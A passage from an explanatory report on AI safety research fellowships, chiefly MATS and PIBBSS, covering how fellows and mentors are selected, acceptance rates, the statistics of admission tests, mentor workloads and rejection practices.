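| MATS 5.0, winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20 | 3.2 |
| MATS 7.0, winter 2025 | about 80 | about 40 | 2.0 |
| MATS 8.0, summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
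| MATS 9.0, winter 2026 | 87 | over 50 | 1.7 at most |
| MATS 10.0, summer 2026 (planned) | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

The number of mentors has grown much faster than the number of fellows, but several mentors now often share a project and some attend meetings only as needed, so each fellow doesn't necessarily get more than three times as much attention as in 2023. The summer 2026 cohort may have been smaller than planned. MATS counted 527 alumni before that summer and 631 in its winter 2027 announcement, though the increase of 104 may leave out people who had taken part before.

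In 2026 MATS went from two cohorts a year to three. Its first autumn cohort runs from 28 September to 4 December, in Berkeley and London. It lasts ten weeks, two fewer than the summer programme, and ends about six weeks before the winter cohort starts on 19 January 2027. MATS has published the autumn streams and how their mentors work, but not the number of fellows or any results.

The autumn cohort is also the first with tracks in biosecurity and in founding organisations. A track is a broad subject area containing several streams. The other five tracks are empirical research, theory, strategy and forecasting, policy and governance, and systems security. One biosecurity stream studies physical defences against engineered pathogens, for example which protective equipment governments should stockpile and how to distribute it. Another uses mathematical models to compare the cost-effectiveness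 of measures against pandemics, particularly in scenarios where AI makes biological weapons easier to build.

The founding track moves further from the original idea of a research fellowship. MATS argues in *Founding and Field-Building* that AI safety has more promising ideas than people able to run them, and more money than existing organisations can spend. Fellows on this track therefore spend the ten weeks building and launching something, with weekly guidance from people who have founded or run organisations. One stream covers headhunting, large research prizes and the operational side of expanding an alignment team. Applicants to that stream can qualify with an impressive career outside AI safety, such as five years at a leading consultancy, or with experience running a research fellowship.

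## How are fellows chosen?

Tomasz's path to an offer, from a form in January to an email in late March, is typical of MATS. Other fellowships drop or reorder some of the steps, but most begin with a general form, set some kind of test and finish with an interview. They differ more in whether the mentor, the programme's staff or both make the decision.

### From the form to the offer

In *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, a recent graduate in mathematics and computer science describes applying to MATS for autumn 2026. They had written research papers in mathematics and automated planning but had no machine learning on their CV. The general form required a CV, two essays on past work and AI safety, the names of referees and a choice of tracks.

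A week later MATS invited the applicant to the second stage and gave them about a week to finish it. MATS contacted the referees, and the applicant took two tests, each about an hour and a half long, that were only for the empirical track. In the coding test, they wrote code to judge the quality of a language model's output. They found the instructions confusing and scored 435 out of 600, which seemed low compared with scores other people had posted online. The second test assessed research taste, meaning judgement about which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. Applicants read about a fictional situation involving AI, suggested hypotheses and decided what to follow up first.

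In the same week, the applicant answered the streams' own questions, most of which were about research they would like to do. MATS had advised that applying to more streams doesn't help much, but the applicant answered 14 questions for nine streams, spending 20 to 25 hours writing about 4,500 words. The applicant now recommends applying to three to five streams.

Mentors who like an application may set a work test, a short sample of the research itself, or go straight to an interview. This applicant heard nothing for several weeks, then had a 25-minute interview with OpenAI's safety team. The applicant began by presenting a paper they had received the day before. They thought their essay was the main reason for the invitation. The offer came within days, and they had to drop out of a master's programme they were about to start. The other eight streams rejected them, as had OpenAI's own fellowship.

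At the end, each stream ranks the people it would take, and MATS makes offers from the top of the lists. The most detailed figures come from an unsigned analysis, dated 10 May, that seems to be an internal working paper at MATS (2026). It's unclear whether MATS checked it or meant the public to see it, and parts of it contradict each other, so its figures are provisional. Its total of 126 offers does fit the 120 places that MATS had announced for summer 2026. The table follows that round's applicants, using the analysis's page *How many applicants made it to each stage?*

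| Point in the process | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screening | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the streams | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got a work test, interview or ranking from a stream | 519 | 23.6% |
| Made at least one stream's ranking | 189 | 8.6% |
| Got an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

### Choosing by mentor or centrally

In 2023 MATS left nearly all the selection to mentors, because it believed they were the best judges of who could contribute to their projects. Many set demanding tasks. According to Rocket and colleagues, one mentor asked applicants to spend about ten hours on a small open problem in interpretability and show their progress. In the next round, another mentor asked for the applicant's favourite definition of a stochastic hybrid system (a mathematical model that combines smooth change, sudden jumps and chance), and anyone without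 one was probably a poor fit for that stream.

Mentors' standards varied widely. In summer 2023 one mentor accepted 31% of applicants, and another accepted nobody because no application was good enough. Rocket and colleagues knew that the hard tasks put off some promising people, but they thought this was worth it. They expected most of the programme's impact to come from a few exceptional fellows, so they cared most about telling very good applicants apart.

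This method took time from mentors' research, and they didn't always use the information they had. One mentor in winter 2023–24 rejected an applicant with a perfect score on a coding test, and later told MATS they wished their applicants had more programming experience. Another mentor knew one of the applicants, so MATS asked for a more rigorous process. The mentor built a spreadsheet of scores and complained that this took a lot of time for little benefit. One mentor wanted better coordination between streams.

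MATS wanted to run the coding tests for mentors that winter, but it could only afford to test 20–32% of each mentor's applicants, so mentors still had to read every application to decide who should take one.

By summer 2026, according to the unsigned analysis, MATS had moved to a central review. A language model screened the general forms, then scored the remaining applications against a set of criteria. Mentors saw only the applicants who passed, so they didn't have to read most of the 2,203 applications. A central review also holds all applicants to the same standard, whichever mentor they prefer.

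However, the analysis found that interpretability streams tended to favour mathematics and research skills, while streams on AI oversight and control favoured software engineering and soft skills such as communication. A single score has to be a compromise. An applicant with an unusual profile may also be rejected at the central stage and never reach the one mentor who would have wanted them, and nobody would notice the mistake.

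The two methods are easier to compare at other programmes. LASR Labs accepts people first, puts them in teams and then matches each team with a project, so applicants don't know what they will work on. At SPAR, a part-time, unpaid online research programme, the mentor alone decides whom to accept. In autumn 2025 one SPAR project got 249 applications and another got five. According to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, 13% of people who applied to one or two projects got a place, compared with 33% of those who applied to six to ten. The second group may have been keener or better prepared, and its chance per application was lower.

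### Acceptance rates and backgrounds

The table gives MATS's acceptance rates. Those from winter 2025 onwards are rough, because they divide the cohort sizes MATS has published (or, for summer 2026, the number of offers) by the counts of applications in the unsigned analysis, most of them from its page *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*

| Cohort | Applicants | Admitted | Rate |
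|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 461 | 69 | 15% |
| Winter 2023–24 | 429 | 63 | 15% |
| Winter 2025 | 878 | about 80 | 9% |
| Summer 2025 | 1,454 | 98 | 7% |
| Winter 2026 | 1,296 | 87 | 7% |
| Summer 2026 | 2,203 | 126 offers | 6% |

The first row shows places in the remote training phase. Two mentors then made most of the cuts in a second round of selection. The acceptance rate for the main phase was 13%.

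Places roughly doubled in three years while applications nearly quintupled, so the acceptance rate fell. The fellows aren't necessarily better as a result, since the extra applicants could be weak.

MATS told applicants for winter 2023–24 that its ideal candidate had the equivalent of an introductory alignment course, experience of technical research at postgraduate level and a wish to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. For some mentors, engineering experience could replace research. It encouraged others to apply too, and the people it admitted had quite different backgrounds:

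| Highest level of education, finished or in progress | Summer 2023 | Winter 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree or less | 37% | 41% |
| Master's degree | 40% | 30% |
| Doctorate | 23% | 28% |

The share of applicants with a doctoral-level education rose from 20% in summer 2024 to 28% in winter 2026, according to an unsigned analysis. The analysis lists 8% for summer 2026, but that column of its table adds up to only 75%, so many applicants are probably missing.

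The analysis also found that a reference from someone at an AI safety organisation was more closely linked to selection than any other kind of reference. These referees can judge relevant research, so mentors have good reason to listen to them. But this gives an advantage to people with contacts in the field, and MATS was meant to help people without them.

### Do the tests pick the right people?

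After the summer 2023 program, Rocket and colleagues at MATS wrote that some fellows were unlikely to do research useful enough to justify mentoring them, and that the application could have revealed this. They planned to screen harder for software engineering, which led to the coding tests that winter. Of accepted fellows, 40% had a perfect score, compared with 15% of applicants.

The unsigned analysis tested how well the same kind of score had worked in the three cohorts from winter 2025 to winter 2026. The scores predicted who got in. A randomly chosen successful applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 70–78% of the time. But among the fellows, scores had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings, according to the page *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* The correlations were −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02, on a scale from −1 to 1 where zero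 means no relation. The analysis recommended giving the test less weight or dropping it.

That might be a mistake, because the mentors rated only the people who got in. Suppose ten people apply to a small fellowship and take a test. The bottom row shows how good each would be at research if they all got a place.

| Applicant | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
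| Test score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Research ability | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 8 |

The test predicts research ratings very well, with a correlation of 0.93 across all ten applicants. The fellowship takes the four with the highest scores, G to J, whose research ratings average 7.5. The six it rejects would have averaged 3.5. But the organisers only see the research of G to J, whose ratings are 8, 7, 7 and 8, and among those four the correlation between score and rating is zero. The organisers conclude that the test is useless and drop it, and the next year they admit people like A and B, whom the test would have rejected.

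Statisticians call this range restriction. The test has already removed the people with low scores, so the remaining scores are too similar to reveal much. If *r* is the correlation among all applicants, and *u* is the spread of the fellows' scores as a fraction of the applicants' spread, the correlation among the fellows should be about *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²). For a moderately useful test with a correlation of 0.3 among applicants, the correlation would be only about 0.16 among fellows whose scores were half as spread out.

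With about 70 fellows in a cohort, chance typically shifts a correlation by around 0.12 either way, so one result near zero would mean little. Three such results in a row are harder to dismiss as chance. Range restriction can shrink a positive correlation but can't make it negative.

Even if coding skill matters, the way MATS chose fellows could hide its value. MATS didn't admit people on the test alone, so someone with a low score usually needed another strength, such as good research experience, to get in. Poor coders who became fellows would therefore tend to be unusually good at something else, which could make up for their weaker coding. There is a hint of this in all three cohorts, where fellows with higher coding scores got somewhat lower ratings for commitment to the programme's mission.

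Mentors' ratings are also a poor measure. Rocket and colleagues warned that each mentor applies their own standards, and the unsigned analysis found that the separate ratings mostly reflected a single overall impression. MATS could settle the question only by admitting a few people regardless of their score and seeing how they did, which would use places that other applicants wanted.

A student group at Yale found that interview scores for its fellowship didn't predict how involved people became. In the comments on *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive*, a reader asked whether range restriction explained this. An organiser agreed that it might for two of the cohorts, in which the group interviewed 37 and 40 people for about 15 places. In the spring cohorts, however, the group had admitted most applicants, so there was more variation among those admitted.

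The unsigned analysis also tried to predict mentors' ratings from the whole application. Its summary says that applications explain at most about 25% of the variation in ratings, but its page *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* gives 8%, 34% and 26% for the three cohorts. Each figure comes from fewer than 70 fellows, and in groups that small, chance alone will seem to explain some of the variation. The standard correction, assuming seven predictors, would reduce the 34% to about 26%. Range restriction has the opposite effect because the data cover only admitted fellows, so applications may well be more predictive among applicants in general. They are probably better for ruling people out than for ranking the best.

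### Seven programmes at once

Many people apply to several fellowships because any one decision is so uncertain. The blogger yeedrag applied to seven programmes and recorded the hours it took. These included Astra, a fellowship at Constellation, and MARS, a mostly online programme for students that begins with two weeks in Cambridge.

| Programme | What followed the first form | Hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
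| SPAR | Two half-hour interviews | 9 | Place, after a mistaken rejection |
| MATS | Coding test, essays for streams, research proposal | 22 | Rejected |
| CHAI | Coding test | 3 | No answer yet |
| MARS | Questions on specific projects | 4 | Rejected |
| Astra | Five-hour research exercise, written work tests, interview | 15.5 | Place, accepted |
| ERA | Recorded answers, then an hour's interview | 3.5 | Place |
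| LASR Labs | Test of coding and machine-learning basics | 4 | Withdrew before the final interview |

yeedrag's applications took about 60 hours in total, and would have taken slightly more if MATS and Astra didn't share coding scores and references. The two programmes made opposite decisions based on much of the same evidence, including a perfect score on the coding test. yeedrag liked ERA's process best. It was among the quickest, and the final interviewer asked difficult, abstract questions about AI safety that yeedrag found valuable to think through.

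Several programs made administrative mistakes. CHAI accidentally invited everyone to its second round, then an hour later sent a rejection to those who hadn't got through, and another a week after that. MARS sent an email that let rejected applicants see who else it had rejected. SPAR rejected yeedrag because of a misunderstanding, which came to light only because the two mentors who had interviewed yeedrag got in touch to ask what had happened.

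The autumn applicant to MATS thought 12 hours was a sensible amount of time to spend on questions from streams. If the 804 people who reached the streams in summer 2026 had each done that, they would have spent about 9,600 hours in total competing for 126 offers.

Programmes also tend to set deadlines close together. In *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety*, a MATS fellow who had also applied to seven programmes pointed out that a week is enough for one second round but not for several. Reading properly about ten mentors takes more than three hours. Tight or unclear deadlines favour people with free time over people with full-time jobs, and the fellow asked programmes to give candidates at least two weekends. The fellow also found test-monitoring software so unreliable that a programme accepted one of their attempts only because they had recorded their own screen.

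### What a rejection means

MATS said of its winter 2023–24 round that the rejected applicants closest to the line were "generally quite talented". The unsigned analysis suggests there were 63 such close rejects in summer 2026, people whom at least one stream thought good enough to rank but who ended up on a waiting list. Their later careers could help to show whether fellowships train people. SPAR tells applicants that the difference between the people it accepts and rejects "can be small", and that a brilliant person may be rejected because the mentor needed a different skill.

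Many programmes nevertheless send every rejected applicant the same letter. The MATS fellow who applied to seven programmes received letters in which organisers said how impressed they were, and found them hollow. They suggested that organisers who mean it should write real recommendations for strong applicants they reject, covering each person's strengths and weaknesses and the reason for the decision. Another fellowship could then fast-track that person without repeating all the assessments. This would take much more effort than a standard letter, and programmes would have to trust one another's judgement.

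*How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (updated September 2026) compares rejection letters from more than 20 organisations. Almost all of them encouraged people to reapply, and nearly half recommended BlueDot, which is little use to someone who has already taken its courses. MATS had different letters for different stages, and sent one applicant who reached the third stage long comments on their work test, many of them written by a language model. ML4Good, which runs introductory training camps, had seven versions of its letter, including one for overqualified applicants. The author has since published *AI fellowship rejection letter templates and lessons* for organisations that give rejected applicants no advice.

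The person who mainly wrote Constellation's rejection letter replied that they had learned from the comparison and would welcome further suggestions. Another commenter cautioned that individual feedback is a lot of extra work and, in some countries, could expose an organisation to a legal claim if it suggested unlawful discrimination. They still thought people who reached the last round should get some, since they had given the most time.

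Repeated rejection can make people doubt that they belong in the field. In *I am unable to get any AI safety related fellowships*, one applicant asked what they were doing wrong after every programme had rejected them. Someone who advises decision-makers at major technology companies on AI safety answered that they too had been rejected by every fellowship they had applied to in at least five years. This might mean that selectors miss good people, but fellowships are mostly for people starting out, so the adviser may have been too senior.

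Applying again seems worthwhile. In summer 2026 about a quarter of MATS applicants had applied before. According to the unsigned analysis's page *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, streams ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. Some had probably improved since they last applied, but people who were far from getting a place are also less likely to reapply.

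## Who are the mentors, and why do they give their time?

MATS mentors, like the applicants who compete to join their streams, have had to apply to the programme. Most have a job elsewhere and take on fellows alongside it. The employers MATS listed for its summer 2026 mentors included Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute, non-profits such as Redwood Research and METR (which tests what AI models can do on their own), and policy organisations such as GovAI and RAND.

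The biosecurity and founding tracks have brought in mentors from a wider range of backgrounds. The mentors MATS lists include an Oxford protein chemist, the chief executive of the forecasting site Metaculus and the head of BlueDot Impact. Three others work at Coefficient Giving, the fellowships' largest funder. MATS would find it awkward to turn down a mentor whose employer pays for so much of its work, though these three may well be the best people for the job. Another MATS mentor, Gary Abel of Fourth Eon Biosecurity, has also mentored for SPAR and ERA, so adding up the mentors at every programme would count some people more than once.

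Mentors usually commit an hour a week, but the arrangements vary among the streams in MATS's *Summer 2026*. A mentor in agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an ideal agent would reason, offers each fellow a one-hour individual meeting and a two-hour group meeting. Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher, schedules one hour for the whole group and arranges extra meetings as needed. In the autumn cohort, one biosecurity mentor offers half an hour on Mondays and Thursdays and warns applicants not to expect code debugging.

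In winter 2023–24, the median fellow got two hours a week of a mentor's time and the average was three, so a few fellows must have got much more than the rest. A mentor who gives three fellows two hours each spends six hours a week with them, most of a working day, in addition to any time spent reading drafts and applications.

Few mentors take large groups. Neel Nanda, who has supervised about 60 MATS fellows over the years, is an exception. In winter 2024–25, 15 mentors were due to have two fellows each.

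MATS treats mentoring as voluntary work. In its account of one winter's selection, it thanked the people who "volunteered to give their time". It mainly offers mentors help, by advertising the places, assisting with selection, and handling logistics and support for fellows. A mentor who supervises during working hours still draws a salary, so their employer in effect donates some of their time. An independent researcher or doctoral student has no employer to cover that time.

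### What mentors hope for and what they get

MATS asked the mentors of winter 2023–24 why they had signed up and what they had gained. The most common benefits were helping new researchers, gaining mentoring experience, advancing AI safety in general and advancing their own projects. Slightly more mentors than expected said they had helped newcomers and learned to mentor, but far fewer than expected said the programme had advanced their own research agenda. MATS attributed this to first-time mentors who had hoped for more than a fellow can do in ten weeks. Sixteen of the 23 mentors it named were new.

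Of the mentors surveyed, 95% said that taking one more fellow would have slowed their own projects, and 20% said it would have taken time from the fellows they already had, though at most 23 mentors answered. Mentors rated their likelihood of recommending MATS to other researchers at 8.2 out of 10 on average, a point below the fellows' average.

For some mentors, the main gain was learning to supervise. One said that the winter had put them three to six months ahead, and that they would now take two or three interns at CHAI in the summer, when they might otherwise have felt confident taking only one or two. Others gained a colleague. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of alignment, said that an earlier cohort had led to someone being hired to work on her agenda. Another mentor said that without their mentoring, two fewer people would probably have had a fellowship that winter.

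Mentors put a median value of $3,000 on research management and reported a median of four extra productive hours over the ten weeks. That is $750 an hour, which seems high. MATS calculated an average of $690 an hour among mentors who reported gaining any time. But some mentors who gained no hours still put a dollar value on the service, so they valued something other than time, perhaps early warning that a fellow was stuck or unhappy. More than half of the mentors also said they probably wouldn't have done the research manager's work themselves if fellows had asked.

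MATS hoped that research managers would eventually let each mentor take more fellows. Saving four hours would free only a fifth of the time needed for another fellow, who would take 20 hours over the same period at two hours a week. The average saving was higher, at 8.9 hours, so a few mentors may have saved enough to take another fellow. For most, research management seems to have improved supervision without greatly reducing the time it took.

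### Mentors with little time

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts, and 72 of them (46%) replied. Among respondents, 72% said mentorship was the most valuable part of MATS or a significant part. Mentors who provided less value generally had very little time or less mentoring experience. Those who provided the most included several safety researchers at frontier labs, so a demanding job doesn't by itself make someone a poor mentor.

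MATS didn't publish figures for this comparison, which doesn't separate the effect of a mentor's time from that of their experience. A mentor who is new to supervising may run a short meeting badly, while an experienced one may get a lot done in the same time. Comments from the winter 2023–24 fellows suggest that both matter. One fellow, who worked remotely, met their mentor once a week for 20 to 30 minutes in the last few weeks, spent most of that time giving updates, and got almost no help with the project between meetings. Another wished their mentor had more time, but called the time she did have "extremely valuable".

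Some fellows whose mentors were not very involved got help from other people. One thought their mentor had not been involved enough, but got sufficient guidance from another fellow, a research manager and conversations around the office. A fellow working from home would have found this help harder to get.

### The chain of trust

For winter 2023–24, MATS's executives chose the mentors. They considered how much a person's research might reduce catastrophic risk, what experts they trusted thought of it, and what the person would otherwise do with the time. They also worried about accidentally steering the whole field, since MATS had about 60 fellows and they estimated that there were only about 500 technical AI safety researchers.

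The next winter, MATS gave outside advisers much of the responsibility for choosing mentors. In what it called a "chain of trust", MATS chooses advisers, who choose mentors, who choose fellows, who often choose their own projects. MATS's staff oversee each step but don't have to be experts in every kind of research.

MATS listed about 100 possible advisers, invited about 30 and got 12. They worked at non-profits, policy think tanks, grant-makers and the safety teams of frontier labs. Six worked on control or red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), six on interpretability, and only one on agent foundations.

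The advisers had 87 applications to consider from prospective mentors, who together expected to take 223 fellows. MATS planned for 80. Advisers mostly rated people in their own areas. For each applicant, they could give a score from 1 to 10, a minimum and an ideal number of fellows, their confidence in the rating and any conflict of interest. The median applicant had four ratings. All had at least three except one late applicant, who had one.

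MATS's rule of thumb was to accept any prospective mentor with an average rating of 7 or more. It also accepted some of those between 5 and 7, to keep the research varied and to correct for any bias in its choice of advisers. For neglected subjects, it paid special attention to the advisers who specialised in them.

Each applicant received only about four ratings, so one sceptic could matter a lot. Suppose three advisers give an applicant 8, 7 and 7, an average of 7.3, which is enough for a place. If a fourth gives 5, the average drops to 6.75, and the applicant's place depends on whether MATS wants more of that kind of research. MATS took account of advisers' confidence, so a 5 from a hesitant adviser would have counted for less than a 5 from a confident one.

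MATS then decided how many fellows each mentor could have, using the advisers' recommendations and, for returning mentors, ratings from research managers and former fellows. After it thought it had finished, MATS accepted one more applicant because that person was very prominent in the field. Some mentors took fewer fellows than MATS offered them, so MATS gave the spare places to other mentors and brought in more mentors from its waiting list. It ended up with 77 fellows, three short of its target.

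The table shows the results by track.

| Track, winter 2024–25 | Applied to mentor | Accepted | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 24 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 17 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 18 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Agency (how ideal agents behave and interact) | 15 | 6 | 10 |

MATS accepted 61% of mentor applicants in oversight and control but 29% of those in interpretability. The accepted interpretability mentors got the most fellows each, about 2.6 on average. (The tracks add up to 86 applicants, not 87.)

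### Can outsiders check the advisers?

When MATS published this account, it gave the advisers' fields and types of employer but not their names. One reader objected that outsiders could learn almost nothing from such totals, because knowing that some advisers had worked at a frontier lab or were interested in control didn't help anyone decide whether to trust their judgement. The reader wanted names, which would also let people hold individual advisers to account.

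MATS replied that it had promised not to identify advisers without their consent. It compared the process to anonymous peer review at a journal, where reviewers can be frank without fearing reprisals and the editors, in this case MATS's own team and its main funders, answer for the result. The reader answered that anonymous review was a recent habit in science, without a great record, and suggested letting advisers choose to be named. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker, had done this. Only a minority of its recommenders had gone public, but the reader thought even a few names helped.

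MATS later did much the same, naming ten of the twelve advisers. The other two asked to stay anonymous. All ten advised again for summer 2025, along with five new advisers, whom MATS also named.

At least five of the ten advisers, including Nanda, Ethan Perez and Marius Hobbhahn, have been MATS mentors. MATS said that advisers had to declare conflicts of interest and that it ignored any ratings they gave themselves. But mentors compete for a fixed number of places, so an adviser who also wants fellows has a small stake in everyone else's rating. This would be hard to avoid entirely, because the people best able to judge a research agenda tend to be those pursuing a similar one.

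The names still don't explain the low acceptance rate in interpretability. MATS had said after winter 2023–24 that it wanted fewer mechanistic interpretability mentors. The advisers might have rated those applicants lower, or MATS might have passed over more of those rated between 5 and 7, where it had discretion. Average ratings for each track would help settle this, and MATS could publish them without revealing who gave which score.

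### Fewer fellows per mentor

The number of fellows per mentor fell from 4.0 in summer 2023 to 1.7 in summer 2025, with 1.2 planned for summer 2026. In winter 2023–24 it was either 3.2, based on the 20 mentors in MATS's summary, or 2.7, based on the 23 mentors MATS names.

Mentor applications to MATS rose from 87 for winter 2024–25 to 115 for summer 2025, and MATS accepted about half of the summer applicants. Smaller streams mean that fewer fellows suffer if a mentor turns out badly.

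The fall doesn't show that fellows get more attention, because mentors often share projects. Some co-mentors are as involved as the primary mentor and others are much less involved, but a simple count of mentors weights them all equally.

The average also doesn't show how unevenly fellows are divided among mentors. If one mentor has eight fellows and seven mentors have one each, the average is just under two, but more than half of the fellows are in the group of eight. Winter 2024–25 was similar. There were about two fellows for every mentor, but the median fellow shared a mentor with two others, up from one the previous summer.

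Hours of mentoring per fellow would be a better measure. But MATS promises only a minimum for 2026, and fellows may get more, so supervision per fellow could have risen, fallen or stayed the same since 2023.

### Many volunteers, few supervisors

Mentors wanted 223 places in winter 2024–25, which seems hard to reconcile with what employers say. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that AI safety organisations lack senior researchers who can mentor and supervise juniors. One reader of MATS's account of mentor selection had assumed that busy researchers would be hard to recruit, and called the 87 mentor applications "wild".

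Not everyone who offers to mentor is rated highly. MATS accepted 38 of the 87 people who offered. The 49 it turned down may include good supervisors, since places were limited. But MATS had trouble filling the last few places despite having so many offers. Perhaps it wanted few of the remaining applicants, or perhaps those on the waiting list had made other plans by then.

A lack of funding also kept some willing mentors out. Around that time, Kidd told donors that MATS could add interested mentors and fellows at $35,000 per fellow. At that price, the 143 fellows mentors wanted beyond the number MATS had planned for would have cost about $5 million. Some of the surplus therefore came from a shortage of funding, which is not the problem for employers with vacancies they can already pay for.

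Mentoring a fellow also differs enough from supervising a new hire that someone could sensibly volunteer for the first and refuse the second. A MATS mentor who gives two hours a week for ten weeks spends about 20 hours on a fellow. MATS finds the applicants and houses the fellow, a research manager follows up each week, and a third party pays the stipend. The mentor can decline to continue at the end. A senior researcher who gives a new hire the same two hours a week spends about 90 hours in the first year, usually without a research manager. They also have to find the next project when the first one ends, and deal with the consequences if the hire isn't good enough.

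Many mentors are fairly junior, too. Jérémy Scheurer, who mentored in winter 2023–24, praised MATS for giving "up-and-coming researchers" experience of mentoring. Employers are short of people who can run a team, and a researcher who can guide one person through a narrow experiment may not yet be able to do that. Some will learn to with practice. The mentor who went on to take more CHAI interns is an example, which suggests fellowships could ease the shortage of supervisors a few years later, as well as supplying more juniors who need supervising.

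Mentors are also scarcer in some subjects than in others. In 2024 a commenter who worked in AI policy pointed out that MATS chose both mentors and fellows, so it was partly responsible for how many fellows wanted to work at frontier labs. The commenter wanted many more governance mentors. Kidd answered that MATS had been trying to find them for well over a year. For winter 2022–23 it had supported two, Richard Ngo and Daniel Kokotajlo, but both declined to take fellows beyond the training phase. The next summer MATS approached seven people, and one was interested. Before summer 2024 it approached 25, and seven were interested.

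Kidd thought that other programmes, such as those at RAND, GovAI and ERA, were already making good use of the available people. He also suspected that some governance researchers didn't want to be associated with alignment or with Berkeley's rationalist community, a social and intellectual scene that has long worried about AI risk. Recruitment had improved by the following winter, when 15 people had applied to mentor in governance and strategy, but the six MATS accepted had only eight fellows between them.

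### When a mentor drops out

A programme that relies on volunteer mentors can't demand much commitment from them. From 2022 onwards, MATS let mentors leave at any time, which probably helped to recruit them but put fellows at risk. Mentors pick fellows for their own projects, so if a mentor leaves, a fellow chosen for knowing about stochastic hybrid systems may not suit any other stream. The fellow could also lose the endorsement that counts towards an extension and the reference that would help with a job.

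Mentors also change jobs. One of the biosecurity mentors at Coefficient Giving recently moved from research to making grants, and another joined only in March 2026. These moves may not have affected any fellows, but a mentor who changes employer during a fellowship may have less time, lose access to the models or data that a project uses, or need a new manager's permission to continue. The problem would be worse at an organisation like the Alignment Research Center, where fellows work in its office.

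Other programmes compete for the same mentors. During winter 2023–24, Constellation ran the Astra Fellowship and a programme for visiting researchers, and some MATS mentors said they would have mentored elsewhere if not for MATS. When a mentor moves between programmes, the field as a whole may lose nothing, but the programme they leave is short a mentor for its next cohort. Anthropic's own fellowship now also takes up its researchers' time. The MATS stream run by Anthropic researchers is especially exposed, because one company's decision could remove many mentors at once. MATS called it the "megastream" in summer 2026, when researchers from Redwood Research and OpenAI were also pitching projects. By autumn, MATS was calling it the "Anthropic Stream" and no longer mentioned the others at the pitch session. This may only be a change of wording, but if the others have left, the stream now depends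 more on one employer.

Programmes have several ways to reduce the risk of relying on one mentor. The simplest is for two mentors to share a project, so that the second already knows the work and could take over. In one autumn stream on scheming, meaning AI systems that secretly pursue their own aims, two mentors supervise together, though the fellow may end up working mainly with one of them. A biosecurity mentor who runs a university research group gives the fellow another contact, a postdoctoral researcher or doctoral student who provides feedback about once a week. This takes little of the senior mentor's time and also trains the junior one.

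The Alignment Research Center goes further by taking fellows as an organisation. It pairs each fellow with the most suitable mentor, and some fellows work with more than one. A typical fellow also spends about a quarter of their time collaborating with other researchers or learning about their work, so a fellow whose mentor became unavailable would still have colleagues on the same agenda. However, fellows have to want to work on that agenda, and the arrangement doesn't protect them if the organisation itself withdraws.

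Mentors can also share applicants. Conmy planned to interview people from Nanda's trial phase whom Nanda had no room for. These applicants have already done a research project that another mentor could look at, so a mentor with a late vacancy in their stream already has candidates to consider.

Former fellows are the most obvious new source of mentors. Hobbhahn went through MATS, co-founded Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and returned as a mentor and later an adviser. Jesse Hoogland, who mentored in winter 2023–24, runs Timaeus, a research organisation that MATS alumni co-founded. If even one in 20 of the 631 alumni MATS counts came back, it would have more than 30 mentors who were once fellows. But many of the strongest alumni join the frontier labs that already supply mentors, and would need time off from those employers to mentor.

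## How does PIBBSS bring in researchers from other fields?

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) recruits people with years of research experience in another subject. Nora Ammann and a colleague known as TJ founded it in 2021. For its first fellowship, in summer 2022, it invited evolutionary biologists, neuroscientists, linguists, sociologists, legal theorists and media scholars, among others. It advertised in places where these researchers would look, such as a computational biology mailing list, where it posted a notice titled *What can we learn from biological and social systems*.

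Brains, ant colonies and markets all produce intelligent behaviour of some kind, and someone who has studied one of them for years may notice things in an AI system that a machine-learning researcher would miss. Matthew Lutz, a 2023 fellow, had studied how predatory army ants behave as a group. For his project, he asked what a collection of language models might be able to do that a single, more powerful model could not.

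PIBBSS calls this its "epistemic bet", but after the first summer it wrote that it was sceptical of "interdisciplinary for the sake of it" and wanted a specific reason to expect one field's knowledge to help with another's problem. It also warned against trusting resemblances. An ant colony and a language model may behave similarly for quite different reasons, because evolution shaped the colony and a company trained the model on text.

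### The first three cohorts

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 20 | 18 | 12 |
| Mentors | 14 | 11 | At least 9 |
| Place | Mostly remote, with an optional office in Prague | Remote for the first half, then six weeks together in Prague | Three months at LISA, the shared office in London |
| Retreats | Two | Two | One |

The 2022 programme lasted 12 weeks and paid $3,000 a month. Fellows first spent six weeks in a reading group on the risks from AI, because many of them knew little about the subject. PIBBSS judged that between six and ten of the 20 fellows made interesting progress, and that the summer made a real difference to what 12 of them did or knew. The second claim is more believable than it would be for MATS, whose applicants have usually found the field already. But it is the organisers' own estimate, and anyone curious enough to apply might have found the field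 without PIBBSS. Of the ten mentors who answered a survey, six said the fellowship was a better use of their time than what they would otherwise have done, and two said it was about as good.

The main failure was that fellows produced too little public writing. One reader of the 2022 review asked why it had no links to results. The organisers replied that some teams had posted their work and others had sent papers to journals or conferences, but several hadn't finished, and some projects had only been meant to inform the mentor's own research. They partly blamed academic careers, since postdoctoral researchers need papers and may hold back an idea for a year when they could have posted it on a forum in a week. Fellows with little research experience also struggled, and PIBBSS became less willing to accept people without graduate-level experience.

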